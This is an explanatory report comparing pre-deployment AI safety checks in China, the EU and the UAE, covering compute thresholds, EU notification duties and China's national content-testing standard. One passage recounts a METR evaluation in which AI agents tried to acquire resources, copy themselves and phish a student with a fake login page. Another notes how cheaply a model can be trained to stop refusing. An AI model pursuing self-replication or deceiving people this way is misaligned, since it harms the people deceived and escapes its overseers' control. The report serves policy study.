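# Pre-deployment safety checks and risk assessments for advanced AI in China, the UAE and the European Union

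## What a pre-deployment check is and who carries it out

A pre-deployment check is any test, assessment, report or approval due before a developer makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available to users. Other industries have had similar checks for decades. Before selling a new medicine in the United States or China, for example, a company must run clinical trials that satisfy the national drug regulator. China, the European Union (EU) and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) now ask for similar checks on AI, but they make different people responsible for them and look for different dangers.

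The comparison with medicines is limited, because a drug has a known purpose and a general AI model does not. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an example. Two people with different aims and skills could get very different results from it, and a tool that writes essays might also produce instructions for a biological weapon. So somebody has to decide in advance which uses to test for, who runs the tests, and what happens if the results are bad.

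### The basic terms

A model is a trained neural network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. A service is a product through which people use the model, such as a chatbot or a programming interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. Hundreds of services can use the same model, and each may add its own filters and instructions. Checking a service can therefore miss what the model would do without those filters, and checking only the model is a poor way to predict what a particular app will show a child.

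Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The abbreviation is easily mistaken for a measure of speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly expands it as operations per second. Lawmakers like the measure because developers can estimate it before they have a finished model to test. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, gives the EU's threshold for its heaviest duties as 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Training compute is a rough guide to capability, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

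A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when given a task. Convergence Analysis describes an early one by METR, a non-profit that designs such tests. METR gave twelve tasks to four AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act on a computer. Three ran on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The tasks tested whether the agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none tricked a university student into giving up login details. One researched a different person with the student's name, then built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page.

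METR's researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but warned that agents with larger models or better supporting software might do much better. Models have since become much more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, and CSIS reports that it could identify thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. Capability evaluations go out of date quickly, and a failed task shows only that one model failed with one set of tools.

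Red-teaming, by contrast, is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, a technique that AI developers borrowed from airport security and computer security. The red team attacks the safeguards: the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the monitoring of accounts, and the limits on who gets access. Safeguards complicate capability evaluation because a model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one. Kodama and Chen explain that, for this reason, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have suitable access to the model, which may include a version with few guardrails.

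Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. An open-weights release like this removes most of the protection that safeguards give, because the developer's filters stay on its own servers and a user with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer also cannot recall the copies. The check before release is therefore close to the last chance to catch a problem.

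### Four forms a check can take

Laws use words like "assessment" loosely. It is more useful to ask who sees the result and who can say no.

In the lightest form of check, the developer or the organisation deploying the system carries out its own assessment and keeps it on file. This can prevent harm caused by ignorance, because somebody has to look for dangers and record what they find, knowing that an investigator may read the record after an accident. It does very little against a developer who downplays what it finds. Convergence Analysis found in 2024 that leading AI companies did nearly all the meaningful research on safety evaluation themselves, in private, with a clear conflict of interest.

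Reporting to an authority removes some of that privacy. Officials learn that a powerful model is coming, can compare one developer's evidence with another's, and can ask about the gaps. The EU relies mainly on this form for the most capable models. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, before fines or orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers do not need the authority's approval to release a model, so it can reach users even if officials are slow to read the report or do not understand it.

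Testing by an outside body addresses the conflict of interest and can find things that the developer missed or preferred not to look for. How much it finds depends on the testers' access, time and expertise. Legislators have been reluctant to make it compulsory. According to CSIS, New York and California each wrote mandatory outside evaluation into a bill but removed it before the final text, while Illinois kept it. The EU's AI Act does not require outside evaluation. Kodama and Chen note that the Code of Practice asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators, except where a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. In the UAE, a national laboratory now offers outside testing and a certification mark.

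Another form of check is permission, without which release is unlawful. Only this form can stop a launch that the developer is determined to go ahead with. China comes closest to this. A company there must complete a filing with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. Permission can be no better than the test it is based on. A regulator that approves a model after asking the wrong questions may do some harm, because users and the developer will both tend to treat the approval as proof of safety. Permission is also required only for what the law covers. Convergence Analysis pointed out that China's rules cover public-facing services but not those that organisations use internally.

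Real systems mix these forms. In a Chinese filing, the company arranges its own assessment and reports to officials, who then make a decision. The European process also starts with self-assessment, and the Code adds outside testing for its signatories.

### The authorities

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the filing system for generative AI. Its provincial offices review applications from local companies before the central office does. The test comes from GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted it. The standard has made the Chinese process much easier to study. In 2024, Convergence Analysis knew that China had mandatory security assessments but could not find out what they contained.

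In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose AI models. This is the legal term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the office has more than 125 staff in six units. One unit deals with AI safety and several others promote AI in industry, science and health, so well under 125 people are available to examine a dangerous model. A panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement. National authorities handle most other AI systems.

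The UAE Cabinet agreed in November 2020 to create the Cyber Security Council, according to the UAE Government's *UAE Cybersecurity Council*. The council was set up to write a national cybersecurity strategy and help create the legal framework around it. It has since issued a security policy for AI, and it governs the national testing laboratory.

The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data is much newer. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced it on 14 June 2026. It merges the government's AI office, its data office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and it reports to the Cabinet. Its name varies by source. Ata uses the longer name in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, while the Dubai Media Office calls it the "Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority" in *Mohammed bin Rashid approves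 establishing "AI" and Data Authority*.

It is unclear how far the new authority will supervise private companies. The official announcement tasks it with setting standards and ensuring compliance "across federal entities", which suggests that it will oversee the government's own use of AI. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the market expects the authority to enforce the data protection law as well. The UAE has never clearly named a body to supervise private companies under that law. The announced mandate does not include a power to license AI models.

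### Two kinds of harm

A check may look for unlawful or harmful content, where the output itself is the problem. Examples include defamatory claims, racial slurs, sexual material and, in China, statements that the law treats as an attack on the state. Testers can put a large set of questions to the service and count the bad answers.

A check may instead look for severe harm that a model's capabilities could cause. Kodama and Chen report that the Code of Practice lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it. The damage happens outside the conversation, in a laboratory or on someone else's network, and may involve no offensive text.

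When a user asks how to make a nerve agent, a content test records whether the model refuses, and a refusal is a pass. A capability evaluation measures whether the model's instructions would work if it did answer, and whether they would help someone who could not have managed alone. The acceptable failure rate also differs. A few bad answers in a hundred may be tolerable if they are insults, but not if they are working weapon instructions, because an attacker can ask a hundred times.

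The two kinds of harm overlap somewhat. Manipulation works through content, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address. The UAE's rules start from a related concern, the security of the AI system itself. The UAE Government's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* sets minimum security requirements for adopting AI, in areas such as access to training data, software patches and attacks designed to fool a model. These requirements are relevant to both kinds of harm, since an attacker who defeats a system's safeguards may intend either. But a system that is well protected against intruders can still give dangerous help to its authorised users.

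Ranking the three places by strictness would be misleading because their checks cover different risks. China can refuse a launch, but it applies this power mainly to content. The EU applies a weaker check to severe harm, waiting for a report rather than approving the launch. A model could pass every question in a Chinese content test and still be capable of breaking into a hospital's computers. Another could have enough evidence on weapons and cyberattack to satisfy the AI Office but fail in China over its answers on politics. The Chinese and EU checks therefore can't substitute for each other, and a UAE security certificate can't replace either.

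### Where each stands in late 2026

China's filing system is in full operation, and the national standard has applied since November 2025.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have bound developers since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers that week about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

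The UAE is still building its system. Its laboratory opened in May 2026 to evaluate models, agents and applications before deployment (Digital Watch, *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience*). Open Innovation AI (2026), which supplies the laboratory's software, presents it as a way for UAE developers to show that their products meet national requirements before going to market. Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (8 December 2026) reports a federal decree-law requiring federal bodies to assess and classify the risks of their AI systems before and during deployment. The Cabinet has not yet issued the general regulations that will govern how they do this.

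## Which law applies and what triggers it

Before planning any tests, a developer has to find out which rules cover its model and planned release. In the EU, this depends mainly on the model itself, especially the amount of computation used to train it. In China, it depends mainly on whether the public can use the service. The UAE has no general law on capable AI models, so the rules there depend on who the customer is and in which part of the country the company operates.

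### Estimating the compute of an example model

Take an invented language model, Model A. It has 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, but it uses only 100 billion of them on any given piece of text. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts: a routing step picks the parts of the network to use, and the rest sit idle. The developer trained Model A on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A standard formula gives a good estimate of the compute:

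Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
= 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13)
= 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Passing the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula uses the 100 billion active parameters, not the total of 1 trillion, because idle parameters add no operations. Using the total would give 1.8 × 10^26, which is ten times too high.

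A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed actually used. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 52 days to train Model A. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, or any other, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For Model A, that margin gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is entirely above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

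Besides the main training run, developers must count the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including data they discarded. Suppose an earlier model of the same size generated 5 trillion tokens of training text for Model A, and the developer kept only the best trillion. The developer must still count the compute for all 5 trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so this adds 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.9 × 10^25.

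Developers may leave testing, red-teaming and failed experiments out of the compute they report. If a model is distilled, meaning that it learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent" model, they may also leave out the compute used to train the parent. This last exclusion could matter a great deal, because a small model distilled from a very capable one may pick up much of its ability while its developer reports a modest amount of compute.

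### The EU's thresholds

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, without member states having to pass their own laws. Articles 51 to 55 contain the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who departs from them should expect a dispute with the Commission.

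The lower threshold helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb, and the model's range of abilities can override it in either direction. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Model A is clearly general-purpose because it was trained on a wide range of text, using 180 times the threshold.

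The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out duties for all providers of such models. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties do not include testing for dangerous capabilities.

The tests are required for the higher class of models, those with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can raise or lower that threshold but had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the current consolidated text.

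The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. Designation can cover a distilled model that is dangerous but took little compute to train. Unlike the presumption, though, it depends on somebody noticing the model.

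### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters more because laboratories book chips and plan data long before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before training starts.

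Model A would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Its developer can't wait until then to notify, because it already knows from its plan to train on 30 trillion tokens that the model will pass the threshold. If the plan had been for 15 trillion tokens, the estimate would have been 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would not have had to notify at that point. It would still have had to track the total and notify if extra training looked likely to push it over the threshold.

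The notification is short, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining how the developer arrived at it. Providers send it through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also prescribes for later reports and incident notices. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk and may fine the company.

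A provider can argue in the notification that its model does not belong in the class. Kodama and Chen describe a successful argument as a waiver from the AI Office. Model A's developer might well try this. The European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. It will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, and Model A exceeds it by less than a factor of two. As long as the threshold stays at 10^25 while the leading models exceed it by growing margins, more and more developers will have a plausible case.

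This route is still demanding because the provider carries the burden of proof. It has to supply evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, along with details of the model's design and data. It can't rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with dangerous abilities still presents the risk even if its filters are excellent. The filters count later, as part of reducing that risk.

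Contesting the label doesn't delay the provider's duties either. They apply in full until the Commission tells the provider that its challenge has succeeded. If the facts behind that decision later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. When the Commission makes a designation on its own criteria, the duties begin when the provider is told of the decision. The provider must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

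### Who is responsible, and for which release

Most duties apply when a provider places the model on the EU market. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, whether for money or for free. A provider based outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission counts almost any way of making the model available to users as placing it on the market: a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own servers, or a chatbot built into a website or phone app.

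Selling through an intermediary abroad doesn't avoid this. Suppose Model A's developer supplies it to a company in Singapore, which builds an app and launches it in France. The developer then becomes a provider in the EU, unless it had clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model there. If it had, the Singapore company becomes the provider instead and would be responsible for a model it did not train.

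#### Modified models

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, which for Model A is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission.

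The European Commission acknowledges that very few companies will reach that level but defends the test as forward-looking. The test does spare thousands of small firms from paperwork meant for large laboratories, but it is a weak measure of danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet may change the risk more than a much larger training run on medical terminology. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, though it has given no example of doing so.

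#### Open weights

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption covers fewer models than many developers would call "open". A model does not qualify if its licence limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. It also does not qualify if the provider charges for access or collects personal data in return for it, unless the data collection is strictly for security. Licences may include proportionate safety restrictions on use.

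The exemption excludes systemic-risk models, so it does not apply to Model A. Its developer would have the same duties whether it published the weights for free or sold access. If the developer uploaded the weights to a public repository, the developer would be the provider, not the company that runs the repository.

#### Internal use

The European Commission treats a model that a company uses only internally as placed on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An AI agent that runs a bank's fraud checks would probably count, even if no customer used it directly.

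A model that only helps its developer do research is a harder case. A recital, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, exempts purely internal uses like this. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points out that the exemption does not extend to systemic-risk models. On that reading, the Act covers Model A wherever it runs.

A laboratory could dispute this because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create duties on their own, and because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The dispute matters because a capable model can cause damage without being released, for example if somebody steals it or it acts on other people's networks. A laboratory that intends to release the model eventually has a weaker argument, since the Commission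 expects notification before training and risk assessment throughout the model's life.

#### Models from before August 2025

Providers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as work on the same model. A provider that launched a model in July 2025 and has kept updating it therefore appears to keep the later deadline, even if the current version is much more capable. A new pre-training run produces a new model, which gets no grace period. Model A is new, so its developer must comply from the day of release.

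### High-risk systems are a separate matter

The AI Act also regulates AI systems by their purpose, and people often confuse these rules with the ones for models. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets legal requirements. For some products, an outside body must carry out the assessment.

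If a company builds a recruitment tool on Model A, the tool goes through a conformity assessment, but the model itself does not. The duties for the model and the duties for the tool both apply. A system can be high-risk even if it runs on a small model, and using a systemic-risk model does not by itself make a system high-risk.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on sale by those dates will mostly be exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August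 2030. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

Under the same amendment, the AI Office supervises, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own group's model. If such a system needs an outside conformity assessment before launch, the Commission will be responsible for that assessment. The Commission will therefore have a say before launch over some products, though not over the models inside them.

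One rule for systems did take effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not market a system that foreseeably generates child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A developer adding an image generator to Model A's chatbot would need to test for such output before launch, regardless of the amount of compute used.

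### China's trigger is a public service

The highest-ranking Chinese rule here is the Cybersecurity Law, a statute from the national legislature. In October 2025, lawmakers added an article on AI that promises state support for research, better ethics guidelines and closer monitoring of risks. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, notes that the article appears in a chapter on what the state will promote and creates no new binding duties for developers.

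The duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in July 2023. These are departmental rules, which rank below statutes but are binding on companies. The national standard ranks lower still and is only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T indicates, but companies use it to prepare the safety assessment for their filing.

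Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". Providers of other services covered by Article 2 must still follow the content rules.

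The phrase in Article 17 already appeared in rules from 2018, which applied it to forums, chat groups, live streaming and similar services, and to anything else that lets the public express opinions or could move people to take part in a particular activity. This definition gives officials a lot of room to decide what it covers. A tool that only removes noise from photographs should fall outside it, but there is little argument for excluding a general chatbot that will discuss the news.

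Neither article mentions compute or capability. A small company that trains a chatbot with a thousandth of Model A's compute must file before offering it to the public, but a laboratory can train a far more powerful model than Model A and use it privately without filing. China chose this approach deliberately. AI Safety in China reports on a *Science* article by Chinese legal and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argue that China has helped innovation by regulating service providers and exempting research and the open release of models. They also concede that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and recommend more caution with the most advanced ones.

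#### Companion services and ethics review

Some Chinese rules have their own triggers. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that an earlier draft covered all human-like AI, while the final text applies only to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction". It doesn't cover tutoring bots and productivity assistants. Providers of covered services must intervene when a user appears to be at risk of suicide and get parental consent for children under 14, and they may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

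An ordinary assistant built on Model A would not meet that description. It probably would if the developer added a character that remembers the user's troubles and sends affectionate messages every evening, even though the model would be unchanged.

The other trigger comes much earlier, before an AI project goes ahead. Also in April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued final measures on AI ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects at this stage, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. The committee may belong to the organisation or to an outside service centre. This is the main Chinese check that can apply to a model with no public users. It is hard to judge how much the review will catch, because AI Safety in China expects most of the practical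 detail to come from supporting standards that are still being prepared.

#### Plans for a general AI law

China has no equivalent of the AI Act. Three groups of legal scholars have published drafts of one, but none is a government bill. The most recent, a 13-page text published by a team at Nanjing University in April 2026, would set broad principles, ban certain uses, define high-risk activities and leave the details to later regulations. The two earlier drafts, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, are about 30 pages each.

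Opinion in Beijing has been divided. AI Safety in China found two articles in state media that same April arguing against a unified law as too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. The government has since sounded keener to legislate. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards would cover development, which the Interim Measures mostly don't regulate. But faster legislation could equally mean several narrow laws rather than a unified one, and a developer planning a release now should work from the Interim Measures.

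### The UAE's layers of law

No general UAE statute requires a developer to test, report or license a capable model before release. The law firm CMS's May 2026 guide, *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, found no dedicated AI law in force and none on the way. Another law firm, HSF Kramer, reached the same conclusion in June. The later decree-law on federal bodies covers the government's own use of AI.

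The UAE's remaining laws are ordinary ones that apply to AI along with everything else, and they vary by location. Federal law governs the mainland, and individual emirates add their own schemes, such as Dubai's "AI Seal" for verifying AI suppliers. Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own commercial law and courts in the English common-law tradition. More than forty other free zones have only limited commercial and administrative rules. Federal criminal law applies in all the free zones.

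The main UAE federal laws for an AI developer concern personal data and cybercrime. The data law applies to companies abroad that handle UAE residents' data, but the government has never issued the regulations needed to make it fully work. The DIFC goes further than the mainland, with a specific regulation on personal data in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. People there can demand a manual review of a fully automated decision that has serious consequences. Morgan Lewis describes enforcement by the data commissioners in both financial zones as active. All these rules depend on what happens to somebody's data, so a model that could design a pathogen without using personal data would not trigger them.

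The customer's sector can add expectations. The UAE's central bank published guidance in February 2026 on the responsible use of AI by licensed financial institutions, so a bank may ask Model A's developer for evidence even though no AI law requires it. Organisations that follow the Cyber Security Council's AI policy may do the same. A 2018 law on "projects of future nature" offers interim licences for trying out new technology. This is useful to a company whose product doesn't fit existing rules, but the law doesn't impose a general requirement on AI models.

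The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data could eventually change this. Besides its role in government, its mandate includes national AI policy, standards and guidelines, proposals for new legislation, and consistency between federal and local digital projects. A general AI law would therefore probably start there. Its powers over private developers remain an open question. Morgan Lewis notes that it is also unclear how the authority divides work on connected devices with the telecoms regulator, which continues to exist.

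### Four ways to release Model A

The table shows how these rules apply to Model A, assuming that the developer releases it in late 2026 and has not persuaded the Commission to drop the systemic-risk label.

| Release | European Union | China | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Systemic-risk duties apply | Filing required | No AI-specific check; data and criminal law apply |
| Business-only interface | Systemic-risk duties apply | Depends on who has access and what they build | As above, plus any rules for the customer's sector |
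| Open weights | Systemic-risk duties apply, with no open-source exemption | No filing to publish; whoever runs a public service on the model must file | No AI-specific check |
| Internal use | Duties apply if the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights; otherwise open to dispute | No filing; ethics review may apply | No AI-specific check for a private company |

The hardest case in China is a model offered only to businesses through a programming interface. Under the Interim Measures, a programming interface is one way of providing a service, so a developer can't avoid the Measures simply by having no chatbot. It is unclear, however, whether business customers count as "the public". The public is not involved when a manufacturer uses Model A on its own servers to summarise contracts, but the developer would be unwise to assume that it is exempt if any company can sign up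 on a website.

A travel agency that puts Model A into a public booking assistant is offering a service to the public. It can use the lighter registration route only if Model A has already completed a filing. A developer that wants to sell to such customers therefore has a strong commercial reason to file, whether or not the law requires it for the interface.

The laws differ most for models released with open weights. In the EU, the developer must assess Model A's severe risks before it uploads the weights. In China, the Interim Measures place the duty on whichever company later uses the weights to offer a public service, and that company checks its own service and filters. Someone who downloads the weights for private use has nothing to file. Chinese export controls may restrict sending some AI technology abroad, but they serve a different purpose.

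The users' location matters more than the developer's. A company in Abu Dhabi could launch Model A as a chatbot at home without telling any AI regulator. If it planned to offer the same chatbot in France, it would have to notify the Commission before training began and appoint a representative in the EU before the launch.

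## Testing a model against China's national standard

Model A's developer has to complete a safety assessment before offering the model to the Chinese public as a chatbot. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to do one. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers the training data, the model's answers and the service built around the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a full English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

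### Why a recommended standard binds in practice

A company that wants to launch a chatbot has little choice but to follow the standard, because Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a safety assessment without explaining what it should contain, and the standard provides those details. Its introduction also lists support for filing among its purposes. Formally, compliance is optional. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) explained, when the standard was still a draft, that companies could choose whether to comply because it is only recommended.

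Under the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a company that files must submit its assessment report, blocked keywords and test questions, and officials then test the model themselves. A developer could invent its own method, but it would have to persuade officials who work from the standard. Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, describe such standards as references that authorities use when interpreting and enforcing the rules. China Briefing, a business advice site, describes a shift from recommended standard to "de facto obligation".

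The content bans underlying the standard are themselves law. Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits generating content that incites subversion, harms the national image, promotes terrorism or spreads pornography, among other things. It also requires steps against discrimination and respect for intellectual property. The standard's list of risks closely follows this article, so a developer who ignored the standard could still break the law if its model generated the content listed there.

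The standard's main text sets two firm limits. A developer must reject any data source with more than 5% bad content, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The other figures below come from Appendix B. The official Chinese text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), marks that appendix as informative, meaning that it offers reference methods.

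The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the same committee released in February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is an English translation of that document. TC260-003 listed the sample sizes and refusal rates as requirements, so these figures lost some formal force when the document became a national standard. This probably makes little difference to a company that is filing, since Appendix B is still the only official method.

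### The 31 risks

Appendix A lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Testers use the list to judge both the training data and the model's answers. The last column below gives the minimum number of questions a developer's test bank should contain for each group.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 400 |
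| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, regional origin, gender, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, invasion of privacy, defamation | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | Seriously wrong or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance | 40 |

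CSET points out that regulators and researchers elsewhere also recognise risks such as bias, copyright infringement and leaks of personal data, while other risks are specific to China's tightly censored internet. Slightly more questions cover discrimination than cover the group of risks that includes the political ones.

The political risks are harder to test for because their boundaries are vague. Two testers may well disagree on whether a paragraph about a failed infrastructure project "harms the national image", while they can usually agree on whether an answer reveals a home address. The list also includes any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, which no set of questions could fully cover. Under the standard, developers write their own criteria for recognising each risk, so two companies could mark the same answer differently.

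### Checking the training data

The assessment starts before the developer collects any data. For each source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, the developer takes a random sample and measures the share of "illegal and unhealthy" information. This mainly means content that carries any of the 29 risks outside the specialised-services group. If the share is over 5%, the developer may not collect from that source. Otherwise, the developer collects the data, samples it again and discards it if the share now exceeds 5%.

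The developer then filters all the data it has kept, using keywords, human reviewers or classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories. Two spot checks follow:

- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software scans at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

Both checks apply separately to each type of data, so a developer training on text and images needs 4,000 samples of each. The pass mark for human readers is lower, perhaps because they notice problems that a keyword search misses.

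The accuracy of a random sample depends almost entirely on the sample's size, so 4,000 items can give an accurate estimate even for Model A's 30 trillion tokens. If only 95% of the items were clean, the chance of the human check finding 96% or more clean would be well under 1%.

The tolerance is a bigger weakness than the sample size. The data can pass with up to 2% of it flagged by software, which for Model A could mean 600 billion tokens if the bad items are of average length. Every bad item also counts equally toward the percentages, whether it is an ethnic slur or a working recipe for a nerve agent.

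#### Where the data came from

The developer must also show it was entitled to use the data. It needs licences for open datasets, contracts for commercial ones and users' permission to train on what they type. It may not collect web pages whose owners have barred automated collection. If the data include personal information, the developer needs the person's consent or another legal basis, and consent for sensitive information must be separate. To check data the developer gathered itself, a tester takes at least 1,000 items and looks for collection records, then searches 100 of those for material whose owner had barred its collection.

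Data in each language and of each type must come from several sources. A developer using foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio. It counts data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign for this purpose.

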